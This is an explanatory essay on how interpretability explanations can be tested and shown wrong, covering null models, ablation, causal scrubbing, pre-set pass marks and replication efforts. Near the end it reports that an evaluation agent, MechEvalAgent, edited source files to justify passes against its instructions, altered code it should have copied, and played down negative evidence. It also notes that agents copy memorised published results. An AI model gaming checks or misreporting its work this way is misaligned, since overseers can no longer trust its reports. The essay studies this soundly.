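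*Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* applied standard methods from neuroscience, including ablation, to the 6502, an old computer chip that engineers understand completely. The methods produced plausible accounts that missed how the chip works. If researchers had not already known the design, they would have had no obvious reason to doubt those accounts.

Furman's argument only partly fits sparse autoencoders. They did have scores, but dictionaries for random networks often scored about as well, and a score is useful only if bad explanations do badly on it. Batch normalization is also a poor fit, since it came from a part of machine learning with excellent benchmarks. Those benchmarks showed that the method worked but didn't test the explanation for why it worked. The method's success may even have made that explanation more believable.

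Wu and colleagues calculated accuracy guarantees for networks that perform group operations. These guarantees are closer to what Furman thinks is missing, because they clearly separated the coset explanation from the combined one. But the networks had a single hidden layer and performed a task that mathematicians understand completely.

A commenter on Furman's post suggested training networks to carry out a known procedure and checking whether interpretability methods could recover it. Furman agreed that this was valuable but saw a trade-off. Researchers who train the network in the usual way can't be sure it learned the procedure they expected, but if they force it to use that procedure, it may no longer resemble the networks they want to understand. Another commenter objected to using predictive accuracy as a score, because anyone who wants to know what a network will do can just run it.

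### What famous failures cannot show

Well-known failures like internal covariate shift do not show how often accepted explanations are wrong. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* sorts published findings by whether they are valid and whether their field accepts them. People mostly write histories of findings that were accepted and turned out to be invalid, because invalid findings that everyone ignored did little harm and valid ones that everyone accepted give them no reason to look back.

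Testing several common beliefs at once reduces this problem a little. In *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019) tested four beliefs about neural networks that they considered widespread. One concerns local minima, which are settings of the weights where no small change lowers the loss, so training can get stuck. Another concerns the neural tangent kernel, a measure of how much training on one image changes the network's output for another. A third concerns the rank of a weight matrix, roughly the number of independent directions it uses.

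| Belief | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Large networks have almost no bad local minima | Start a network where it copies a simple linear classifier | Training stuck at a loss of 1.57, against 0.006 from a normal start |
| Networks with smaller weights do better on new data | Push the weights towards a larger overall size | 94.9% accuracy, against 94.1% when pushing them towards zero |
| The kernel of a very wide network barely changes during training | Compare it before and after training at many widths | Held for simple networks, but the trend reversed for residual networks |
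| Low-rank weights protect against adversarial attacks | Raise or lower the rank | 35.6% accuracy under attack with high rank, 33.7% with low rank |

None of the four beliefs was entirely correct, but how many failed depends on how strictly one reads them. Goldblum and colleagues proved that bad local minima exist, yet ordinary training still avoids them, so the weaker belief that they are "rarely a problem" in practice was right. The kernel theory described simple networks fairly well once one allows for changes in overall scale. The advantage of larger weights was small, and shrank to 0.2 percentage points when the researchers prepared the images in the more usual way.

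Goldblum and colleagues also chose which beliefs to test, and researchers are more likely to test a belief they already doubt. Their results are good evidence that common beliefs in deep learning can be wrong or too broad, but they do not show how often this happens. Three of the four beliefs also had mathematical theory behind them, so they may differ from conjectures that began in a blog post.

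To get a fair sample, researchers would have to draw claims at random from a list compiled without regard to how the claims turned out, such as every explanation that one year's review articles state without hedging. Before running any experiments, they would write down a test for each claim and what would count as failure or partial success. They would also need to report the claims that were too vague to test, because dropping those would make the field look more reliable than it is. The sample would have to be fairly large, because if 20 out of 50 claims failed, the failure rate for the whole list could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 54%.

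The same sample could help show which of the proposed causes matter. Explanations that failed often used vague terms and vivid examples, but explanations that held up may have used them just as often. If so, those features would not help predict which accepted explanations will fail.

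## What kind of test could show that an explanation is wrong?

Researchers can test an explanation of a network in several ways. They can apply the method that produced it to a network where the explanation should fail, or to a system whose workings they already know. They can also change the network's internals and check whether the predicted effect follows, and they can decide what counts as passing before they see the results. Each of these approaches has exposed false claims that had looked convincing. But other explanations may pass the same tests, and researchers can often find a reason to discount a disappointing result.

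### Randomizing the network

The simplest saliency maps highlight the pixels with the largest gradients, where a tiny change would most affect the score for a label such as "bird". Guided Backprop, a popular variant, produces a cleaner picture by setting negative values to zero at each ReLU as the calculation moves back through the layers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noted that visual appeal had often guided the design of such methods.

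If a saliency map shows what a network has learned, destroying what it learned should change the map. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested this on a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, replacing its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output back to the input. It compared the maps drawn after each stage with the originals. The gradient maps changed, as did those from GradCAM, a coarser method that works from a late layer. Guided Backprop's maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random.

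In a second test, the team trained networks on images whose labels they had shuffled. These networks got more than 95% of the training images right by memorizing them, but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognize it. Some of the maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in a map can easily mistake it for the reason the network chose the label "bird".

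Methods that multiply each pixel by its gradient can also mislead viewers, because a pixel with a value of zero gets a product of zero whatever the network does. Suppose four pixels of a digit have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1, and a trained network's gradients are 0.2, −0.5, 0.8 and 0.3. The products are 0, 0, 0.8 and 0.3. With random gradients of −0.4, 0.9, −0.6 and 0.7, they are 0, 0, −0.6 and 0.7. Both maps highlight the last two pixels. When Adebayo and colleagues randomized real networks, the maps still looked much the same, but the positive and negative values no longer matched.

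Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that these results do not prove that Guided Backprop ignores the model. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a trained network and a random one may depend on the same pixels, and two similar maps could both be correct. They therefore built tasks in which the correct maps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for a trained one.

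Their evidence is mainly example maps judged by eye, the kind of judgment Adebayo's team had warned against, although an espresso and a baboon are easy to tell apart. The objection applies to null models in general. A comparison case is informative only if the claimed structure should be absent from it, and a random network's output does depend on the digit.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Functional MRI divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and the usual analysis tests each voxel separately for activity that coincides with the photographs. Some of the salmon's voxels seemed active. If there are 50,000 voxels and each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about 50 voxels will seem active by chance.

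Bennett's team wanted researchers to correct for the number of tests. When the team made this correction, it found no active clusters. But the paper's only figure shows the uncorrected result, and according to *Go Figure*, an article on how neuroscientists present images, people have often misreported the study as showing that functional MRI is unreliable.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that many interpretability methods also produce plausible findings where there should be none, as Heap's team found when it trained sparse autoencoders on random networks. They propose a general test. The researcher picks a score for the explanation, such as a probe's accuracy, then applies the same method to *B* networks with random weights. The p-value estimates how often a random network would score at least as well as the trained one:

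*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

The team tried this on the claim that BERT, a language model, represents whether a film review is positive. They trained probes on BERT's activations for 1,000 sentences, and on the activations of 20 copies of BERT with new random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, probes on the trained model's middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

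With 20 random networks, the lowest possible *p* is 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05. If one random network does as well as the trained one, *p* rises to 2/21, or 0.095, and the claim fails the test. Such a coarse test can miss a real difference, and the trained model's lead did grow in the later layers. BERT may well have learned something about sentiment, but doing better than chance was weak evidence for it.

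The choice of null model also determines which claim a test could refute. To test whether a small Pythia model represents where places are, Méloux and colleagues randomized its layers but kept its trained token embeddings. The embeddings alone predicted latitude and longitude better than chance, so the comparison tested whether the later layers add anything, and by the end of the model they did. If the researchers had randomized the embeddings too, they would have credited the layers with information that was already in the embeddings.

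Outperforming a random network only shows that training made a difference. A neuron that had learned to respond to open water would also pass this test, even if the researcher had labelled it a boat detector. Méloux and colleagues call the comparison "a very low bar". They want researchers to test each explanation against specific rivals and report how uncertain they are, as researchers do in clinical trials.

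### Systems with a known answer

Another check is to apply a method to something people already understand. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) did this with a simulation of the 6502 chip's 3,510 transistors as the chip started three games.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes removing transistors one at a time from a simulated chip to see whether each of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the others stopped only one game, so a researcher could have wrongly concluded that a transistor was specialized for Donkey Kong. Engineers know that each transistor in the chip does part of a general job, such as adding two numbers.

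Recording the chip's activity was also misleading. A few transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but the five that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it. A search for patterns shared by many transistors did better, and found the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These are real parts of the design, but finding them does little to explain how the chip runs a program.

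The ablations correctly showed whether a game could start without a given transistor, but it would be a mistake to infer the transistor's purpose from that result. Jonas and Kording suggest that ablation would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one sum, instead of starting a whole game. They also warn against generalizing from chips to brains, and the same caution applies to neural networks, which nobody designed in tidy modules. Failure on the chip is a reason to doubt a method, but a method that works there could still fail on a network.

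Researchers can test explanations more directly by making networks whose mechanism they already know. Yona and Greenfeld trained a network on paired photographs in which only one half set the label, so it could reach high accuracy only by relying on that half. Tracr, a program released in 2023, goes further and converts a short piece of code into the weights of a transformer. Researchers can then check whether a method recovers the code, though networks written this way may be much neater than trained ones.

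### What an intervention can establish

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) adopt three conditions that activations must meet to count as representing a property. Each condition gives a test for the invented neuron 417, and the last two require an intervention.

| Condition | Test | The claim fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Predict from the neuron's activation whether a photograph shows a boat | The prediction is no better than guessing |
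| Use | Remove that information from the activation | The network labels boats as well as before |
| Misrepresentation | Copy the activation from a photograph of a boat into a run on a photograph without one | The network is no more likely to answer "boat" |

A neuron could meet all three conditions without detecting boats. If neuron 417 responds to open water and the network uses water as evidence of a boat, the neuron would pass every test on holiday photographs. Copying its activation into a run on a street scene would make "boat" more likely, because the network would respond as if the scene contained water. Researchers would still need the images of boats on trailers to check whether the neuron responds to boats when there is no water.

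*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often claim more than their kind of evidence supports. Its main example is a model's refusal to answer harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusal from a layer's activations, the layer contains that information, but the model may not use it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal on the prompts tested. Other mechanisms may also affect refusal, and the same change may not work on new jailbreaks.

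They consider the hardest claims to support to be a third kind, about what would have happened in a particular case, such as that a certain change would have made the model refuse a prompt that got past its safeguards. This seems too pessimistic for some claims about networks. A researcher can run the same prompt again with one activation changed and see what the model does, whereas a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Claims about a concept, such as what the model would have done if it had recognized the request as harmful, are harder to test because the researcher has to show that the change altered only that concept.

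Ablations can also miss parts that matter when others compensate, a problem that Méloux and colleagues refer to as the "hydra effect".

### Testing a whole circuit

Redwood Research published a method called causal scrubbing in 2022 to test explanations with several parts. The researcher states which differences between inputs matter to each part of the network. She then replaces each part's activation with its activation on a randomly chosen input that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

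Suppose a researcher claims that neuron 417 affects the label only through whether a photograph contains a boat. To test this, the researcher can replace the neuron's activation on a photograph of a boat at sea with its activation on a photograph of a boat on a trailer. If the neuron actually responds to water, the swap will lower its activation, and a network that relies on the neuron will make more mistakes. But an explanation can also pass this test by ruling out very little. If the researcher claims that every detail of a photograph affects the neuron, the test can only swap activations between identical photographs, which changes nothing.

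In 2024 Claudia Shi, David Blei and others turned the usual claims about circuits into formal hypothesis tests. They asked how well a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how much the behaviour depends on that circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. Hand-coded circuits came close to the ideal, while circuits found in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

Tests that could show an explanation is wrong partly rely on comparing the proposed circuit with randomly chosen ones. If a circuit of 20 components preserves the behaviour better than 990 of 1,000 random sets of 20, the result is unlikely to be luck. But most random sets would probably break the model, so this is a weak standard. Comparing the circuit with a rival that someone has proposed for the same behaviour would be a harder test.

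### One network with two circuits

Even a perfect score may not single out one circuit. Suppose a tiny network has to answer "boat" only when a picture shows both a hull and a mast. Let *x*₁ be 1 if there is a hull and *x*₂ be 1 if there is a mast, and let each be 0 otherwise. The network has three neurons:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁)

*h*₃ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

It answers "boat" when *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ is above 0.5.

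| Picture | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | Whole network | *h*₁ alone | *h*₂ − *h*₃ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hull only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mast only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hull and mast | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron *h*₁ counts the parts and fires only if there are two. The other two neurons form a second circuit, which detects the hull and cancels that signal if the mast is missing. Each circuit gives the right answer for all four pictures when the other is switched off, so both pass a test of whether they preserve the network's behaviour.

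Ablating one neuron at a time gives a third, misleading result. Removing *h*₁ or *h*₂ alone changes none of the network's answers. Removing *h*₃ alone makes the network classify a hull without a mast as a boat, because *h*₃ no longer cancels *h*₂. A researcher would conclude that *h*₃ is essential, but the network still answers every case correctly when both *h*₂ and *h*₃ are removed.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence could, in principle, leave only one possible value. The circuit for "boat" is not identifiable from the network's answers to these four pictures. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Pictures of partly hidden objects can distinguish between the possible circuits for "boat". If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 0.7, the whole network gives 1.1 and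 answers "boat". The circuit of *h*₂ and *h*₃ gives 0.7 and also answers "boat", but *h*₁ alone gives 0.4 and does not.

The network uses both circuits, so neither fully explains it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would count an explanation as faithful only to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's own, and both circuits leave out active neurons. But an explanation that has to match every step may be as complicated as the network. A coarser description, such as "it checks for a hull and a mast", avoids choosing between the circuits, though it doesn't explain how the network checks for them.

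According to Méloux and colleagues, researchers who exhaustively searched toy networks found several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even in networks with random weights. They conclude that no single explanation is correct for every purpose. In their view, researchers should specify which questions an explanation must answer, which forms it may take and how they will measure its errors. Evidence can then determine which explanation is best, provided the questions are varied enough to distinguish the candidates.

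### Pass marks set in advance

Popper wanted researchers to decide before a test which results would refute their theory. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four pass marks in advance for an explanation of a small transformer. The transformer read sequences of three kinds of bracket and tracked how many were open and whether the sequence was still valid.

| Comparison between explanation and network | Pass mark | Result | Could it have failed? |
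|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Difference below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | Yes |
| Weights | Squared error below 0.001 | 0 | No |
| Effects of altering single components | Correlation above 0.99 | 0.9996 | No |
| Losses after ablating single components | Correlation above 0.99 | 0.9997 | No |

McCann points out that the three passes are trivial. The explanation was the trained network itself, slightly simplified and with a role assigned to each part, so its weights were bound to match. McCann had planned to write the explanation as code and convert it with Tracr, but decided that the result would reflect what its author wrote instead of what the trained network does. Using the trained network avoided that problem but removed most of the risk that the explanation would fail the test.

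The explanation was at greater risk of being shown wrong when McCann applied it to four other networks, which were trained on the same task and shared the first network's input and output weights. Three of the four passed the test on answers. All four failed the tests on weights, with errors of 0.26 to 0.30, and on the effects of single components, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.69. Without a pass mark, someone could have called a correlation of 0.69 good agreement.

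These failures led McCann to a new conjecture that different networks hold much the same information but along rotated directions. A sparse autoencoder trained on one network reconstructed another's activations less accurately than predicting their average. After a single rotation of the activations, it worked almost as well as on the network it was trained on. The rotation conjecture therefore passed a test it could have failed, although the comparison of weights still failed when it allowed for rotations.

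Someone still has to choose the pass mark. McCann set a limit of 0.0001 for the difference in answers, which means that the network must typically give the explanation's answer a probability of 99.99%. The actual figure was about 99.98%, which missed the limit by an amount that would hardly matter for most purposes. McCann also tested a decoy, a copy of the network altered to confuse neighbouring counts of open brackets. Its difference was about 0.23, nearly a thousand times that of the real network. With a limit of 0.01, the real network would have passed and the decoy would have failed, so introducing known errors may be a good way to choose a limit.

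McCann describes the pass marks as pre-registered. Readers can check this only if the marks appear in a dated public record from before the analysis. Fixing the marks also leaves other choices open. McCann dropped a planned penalty on large weights from the training because it would have kept the network from reaching the limit for its answers. The change was reasonable and McCann reported it, but it made the test easier to pass.

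### Explaining away a failed prediction

McCann's study also illustrates Duhem's difficulty, since a failed prediction was attributed to a side assumption. The original plan was to use attribution patching, a shortcut that estimates effects from the gradient, to predict the effect of altering each component. In five networks, the correlations between predicted and measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59, below the pass mark of 0.99.

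McCann blamed the shortcut, because gradients become small and noisy by the end of training, and replaced it with integrated gradients. This method adds up the gradient along the whole path from one activation to the other. Apart from small calculation errors, the sum equals the measured effect by a mathematical identity, so the new prediction could not fail.

The diagnosis was probably right, since the shortcut did just as badly on a larger language model. McCann reported the change and warned readers not to treat the new correlations as support for the explanation. But someone who saw only the 0.9996 figure would think the explanation had passed a demanding test. Changing a side assumption is legitimate when the researcher then runs a new test that could fail, as McCann did with the four other networks.

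### Rating the methods

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rates four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is reproducible if the same mechanism appears across runs and under small changes, and predictive if it gives correct expectations about new cases.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
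|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No method meets all three standards. Concept bottleneck models are networks that must first predict concepts chosen by experts, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray, and then base their answer on those concepts. The attention row mainly covers heatmaps showing which words a model attends to. These heatmaps often only illustrate the model's behaviour.

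Lee and colleagues give no rule for assigning the ratings, so another team might fill in the table differently. The ratings also apply to methods, but a test can only refute a particular claim. For example, training runs with different seeds contradicted the claim that sparse autoencoders find one correct list of features. Claims about attention can also be tested. Olsson's team made a definite prediction about induction heads, which are a type of attention head, and it could have been wrong.

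### Is there an understandable explanation to find?

These tests can reject a particular explanation, but they cannot show whether a better one exists that people could understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the field depends on an assumption they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form of the assumption is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of systems such as neural networks, given enough time and good tools. The weak form is that they can understand most of it.

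The danger is what Joshi and colleagues call "alien concepts", which a network relies on but nobody can translate into human terms. An unfamiliar concept is not necessarily alien. They mention a 2023 study in which chess grandmasters improved after learning concepts that researchers had extracted from a chess program. This is encouraging, but such a study can only cover concepts somebody managed to teach.

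Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument that the principle is true, and ask others to state it precisely and then prove or refute it. They add that a convincing refutation should make researchers reconsider the whole approach. The principle is still an informal conjecture, because nobody has defined "most" of a network's behaviour or worked out how to measure the share that people understand. If every proposed explanation of a network fails, a supporter of the principle can reply that the right one has not been found yet.

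## Would more replication catch mistakes earlier?

More replication would catch some mistakes in interpretability earlier, mostly coding errors, unreported choices and results that hold for only one model. It would catch fewer weak inferences, because people who repeat a study usually repeat its reasoning. Saxe's team, for example, reproduced the published information bottleneck results with the original code and found the problem only when they replaced tanh with ReLU.

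### What a repeat can find

Lan and colleagues use "replication" for running the same study again and "reproduction" for running it under different conditions. Many other researchers use the two words the other way round, so it is clearer to say what stays the same and what changes.

| What people do | Example with neuron 417 | Errors they can find | Errors they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the same code on the same data | The original program and holiday photographs | Missing files, numbers that don't match the write-up | Any flaw in the design |
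| Repeat the study on new data or another model | New holiday photographs, or another classifier | Flukes, results specific to one model | Mistaking water for boats |
| Test the same explanation by another method | Boats on trailers, or ablation | A wrong explanation | Rivals that nobody has thought of |

Even repeating the study with new holiday photographs would hardly help, because a water detector would almost always pass the test for a boat detector. If ten teams did this, the chance that any of them would see it fail would be below one in ten thousand. The boat explanation would then have ten successful replications, but nobody would have tested it on pictures of open water without boats.

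Rewriting the code from the paper's description falls between the first two rows. Second Look Research, a group that repeats AI safety studies, works this way. Its founding document, *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, warns that an effect may not be real even if its statistics replicate. The group therefore also looks for missing baselines and for limitations that are clear in the code but absent from the paper.

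One of Second Look's replications shows why it can help to rewrite a paper's code as well as run it. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) argued in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* that overlapping features make networks easier to attack. Second Look's fellows confirmed all three main claims about small classifiers, but some numbers differed a lot. For a network with ten classes and five dimensions, the paper reported that 87.2% of answers stayed correct under attack. The released code gave 97.0%, and the fellows' own code gave 70.5%. The fellows had used a stronger attack, which the paper described but the released code left out. Someone who ran only the released code would have noticed a mismatch with the paper but concluded that the network was more robust than reported, when it was less robust.

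### A result that recurs while its explanation weakens

In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported experiments on whether Claude models can monitor and control their own activations. In one, a model was told to copy out a sentence while "thinking about" an unrelated word. The direction for that word was more strongly present in the model's activations than when it was told not to think about the word.

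*Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* describes how Second Look's fellows repeated this on 14 open-weight models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. The effect appeared in all of them. The fellows also used a stricter baseline, comparing the word's direction with the directions for unrelated words instead of with zero.

The effect showed no clear trend with model size. Since even the smallest models showed it, the fellows doubt that it requires metacognition, or some awareness of the model's own processing. They suspect that the instruction simply marks the sentence for attention heads to attend to, a mechanism Lindsey had also suggested. They had only a few models per family, so they could have missed a trend, and nobody has yet traced the attention heads. Still, the replication confirmed the observation and made metacognition, the more exciting explanation, less likely.

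Another of Lindsey's experiments had more mixed results. Lindsey added a concept's direction to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Claude models sometimes detected the addition and named the concept. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no such case in Llama, an open model, even after a search over layers and strengths. According to the post, Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment on other large open models, which could detect an anomaly but not identify it.

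Neither result refutes a claim about Claude, because the models differ. Changing the method is a better way to test the explanation. Other researchers added a condition in which they tampered with the model's input and left its activations alone. They concluded that the model may succeed on the original task by detecting anything irregular, without inspecting its own activations.

### Who repeats studies now

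The oldest organised effort is the ML Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018. Participants pick a published machine learning paper, test its main claims and submit a report for review. The challenge held its own conference at Princeton in 2025. Two workshops that started in 2020, *Insights from Negative Results in NLP* and *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*, publish work that did not turn out as its authors hoped. All three cover much more than interpretability.

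Second Look is newer and closer to the field. *Summer AI safety opportunities at UChicago XLab* lists the Second Look fellowship as one of two programmes at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory in summer 2026. The group chooses papers by how influential and recent they are, how much other research depends on them, how likely they seem to fail and how much a repeat would cost. This is a sensible use of a small budget, but the share of these papers that fail won't show how reliable the field is. The group predicted in its founding document that most repeats would find at most two very minor issues.

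Readers of that document asked whether the group was necessary. One suggested that critics will examine a finding anyway once enough depends on it. The founder replied that by then other people have already built on it. The history of batch normalization supports the founder's point, since thousands of papers had cited the method before anyone directly tested its explanation. But repeating the 2015 study would not have helped much, because the plot of one neuron would probably have looked the same.

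Lan and colleagues propose a website for "continuous reviewing". Researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms that are too small for a paper, and others could comment or take over unfinished work at any time. Users would draft guidelines together and revise them as evidence came in. Each claim could have its own page, linked to the plots and assumptions that support it. If one of those assumptions failed, the site would alert everyone following the claim.

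Such a page could have shown that the "well-known" problem of internal covariate shift rested on a plot of one neuron. It could also have preserved checks that are now hard to find. Lan and colleagues describe a forum comment about a circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". A researcher had retested the circuit with a different method, causal scrubbing, and recovered only a fraction of the original effect. Someone who read only the paper on the circuit would not have learned of this test. The website has no users yet, and its authors acknowledge that it depends on people taking part.

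### Agents that rerun the code

AI agents, which can write and run code with little supervision, might supply some of the missing labour. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built one called MechEvalAgent to check interpretability studies. They tested it on 30 projects: ten attempts by agents to repeat known results, ten answers by agents to open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm, and ten published projects by people.

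MechEvalAgent first compares a project's conclusions with its plan, code and results. It then reruns the experiments from the plan and code without seeing the report, so it can't copy the expected answer. A separate agent compares the two sets of results. Finally, MechEvalAgent tests the findings on a new model, new data or a related task. Bai and colleagues ran every check three times and counted a pass only if all three runs passed.

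Three of the researchers judged the same projects with the same checklists, one person per project. They found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and reported 51 more. Its judgments matched the researchers' more than 80% of the time, compared with about 45% for versions that couldn't run the code. People took 2.2 hours per evaluation on average, while MechEvalAgent usually took under 30 minutes for projects done by agents and about an hour for those done by people.

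More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but this does not mean that 90% of the conclusions were wrong. Agents had produced two thirds of the projects, and many failures were missing packages or code that crashed. A few were more serious:

| Project | What the write-up reported | What the check found |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit for predicting acronyms | A correlation of 0.66 | 0.72 on the full data; the code had used only the first 20 examples |
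| Circuit for choosing between two names | Results that "strongly" support the hypothesis | The circuit kept −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name |
| Circuit for unanswerable questions | An important circuit | Ablating it had 0.73 times the effect of ablating random parts |
| Published work on erasing concepts | Probe results and tests against attacks | No code for either |

Running the acronym project's code again would have produced 0.66 again. MechEvalAgent got a different number because it followed the written instructions, which didn't mention stopping after 20 examples. The shortcut happened to make the result look worse, but the same unreported choice could just as easily have made a circuit look better. In the project on two names, a negative figure means that the circuit on its own slightly favored the wrong name. A careful reader could have caught that contradiction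 without running any code.

People also found 20 failures that MechEvalAgent missed. In one, an agent's report gave a neuron's effect as +0.13 across a whole multilingual task, although the figure came from translation alone. MechEvalAgent was better at tracing what the code did. A human judge criticised one project for switching to a larger model without a reason, but MechEvalAgent found that the code switched only when the first model failed to load.

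### How far to trust an agent's verdict

In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this, so Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and tracked every change. The agent also sometimes altered code it was supposed to copy exactly, and it played down negative evidence when the instructions were vague. An evaluator that does these things can report a failed replication as a success, so someone has to check its work as well as its verdict.

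An agent's memory of published results is harder to control. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may match a published circuit because the paper was in its training data, and that researchers can easily miss this unless they test for it. The problem is worse because the field has only a few well-studied circuits. Bai's ten repeats all used established results, including induction heads, and Bai suspects that memory may explain why an agent claimed strong support from a circuit that didn't work.

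Evidence from astrophysics suggests that researchers can limit how often AI agents copy or recall published results instead of reproducing them. *ReplicationBench* (2025) asked agents to repeat published work in that field. When the researchers left the key values visible in the papers, some agents scored at least 15–20% higher by copying them. When the researchers hid the values, the measured rate of memorised answers stayed below 9%, though the true rate could be higher.

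In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) set agents a harder task. They gave each system only the claim from each of 16 recent interpretability papers, without the paper or its code, and the system had to design its own experiment. This is closer to testing an explanation by another method. They compared their own system, Mechanist, with Claude Code (a general coding agent) and AI Scientist (an earlier system for automated research).

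Three human experts scored each attempt on its use of data, design, execution and analysis. Mechanist scored between 83.3% and 92.2% on the four measures, about 9–13% higher than Claude Code and 31–38% higher than AI Scientist. Mechanist also scored highest when two language models were used as judges, but by smaller margins. Wang and colleagues think the human experts were more sensitive to subtle errors in method. If so, researchers who rely on AI judges will miss some errors that human experts would catch.

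In one such error, Claude Code used a different technique when an experiment required Recursive Feature Machines, a way of finding directions in a model's activations. It also fixed the strength of an intervention without tuning it, while Mechanist chose the strength using separate data. A negative result from the wrong method or a badly chosen strength is weak evidence against the original claim.

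These scores measure how well each system ran its experiments, and Wang and colleagues do not say how many of the 16 claims held up. Part of the score depends on whether the system reached the same conclusion as the original paper or plausibly explained why its own differed. A system would therefore have to persuade the judges if it correctly refuted a published claim, but not if it wrongly confirmed one.

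### Cost, credit and closed models

Cheap agents weaken the objection that replication costs too much, but only for small studies. Second Look's founding document says that computing alone could cost thousands of dollars even for a minimal replication, which is one reason the group hires people instead of offering bounties.

The lack of credit for replication is harder to fix. Lan and colleagues point out that researchers working to deadlines gain little prestige or career benefit from checking someone else's results. Their website would give contributors a public record of their replications and corrections. This would help only if employers took such records seriously, and there is no evidence yet that they would.

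Outsiders can't check claims about closed models directly, because reading or changing activations requires the weights. They can repeat the experiment on an open model, but if it fails there, the claim may still be true of the closed one. Companies can help by inviting independent checks before or alongside publication. A set of commentaries on Anthropic's work by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues includes one by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who repeated some of the findings on an open-weight model. One reader of Second Look's plans thought that AI companies probably repeat important work internally before using it. The founder doubted this, and said outsiders wouldn't benefit from unpublished results.

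Researchers may also soon have far too many studies to check. Bai and colleagues report that submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025. Agents can quickly add to the volume. Wang's team had each system write 140 hypotheses in each of four areas just to measure how varied the hypotheses were.

Agents can produce replications just as easily, but a replication is useful only if it could fail. A hundred automatic repeats of the holiday photograph study would make the boat explanation look very secure, even if none of them could have shown it was wrong. By contrast, one outside check of Goodfire's claim about sparse neurons, which covered 23 models and appeared within 18 days, showed that the original figure was less general than it looked. Agents would be most useful for running comparisons that researchers tend to skip, such as a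 second training seed or a network with random weights.

### What psychology gained

Psychologists have tried replication on a much larger scale. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported repeating 100 psychology studies. Statistically significant results appeared in 97% of the originals but only 36% of the repeats. Jones (2026) writes that SCORE, a seven-year project on the social sciences that has now ended, also found that only about half of the papers it tested held up with new data. Assistant Village Idiot's *Replication* (2026) gives the figure as 49% of 164 studies, and adds that fewer than 30% of 600 papers included enough detail to attempt a repeat.

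These projects gave psychologists an estimate of how often published findings replicate, which interpretability researchers do not have. They also showed that informed guesses can help researchers decide which studies to repeat. According to Jones, people's predictions of which papers would replicate were at best 76–78% accurate. But a failed replication does not always mean the first study was wrong, since small differences in procedure can legitimately change a result.

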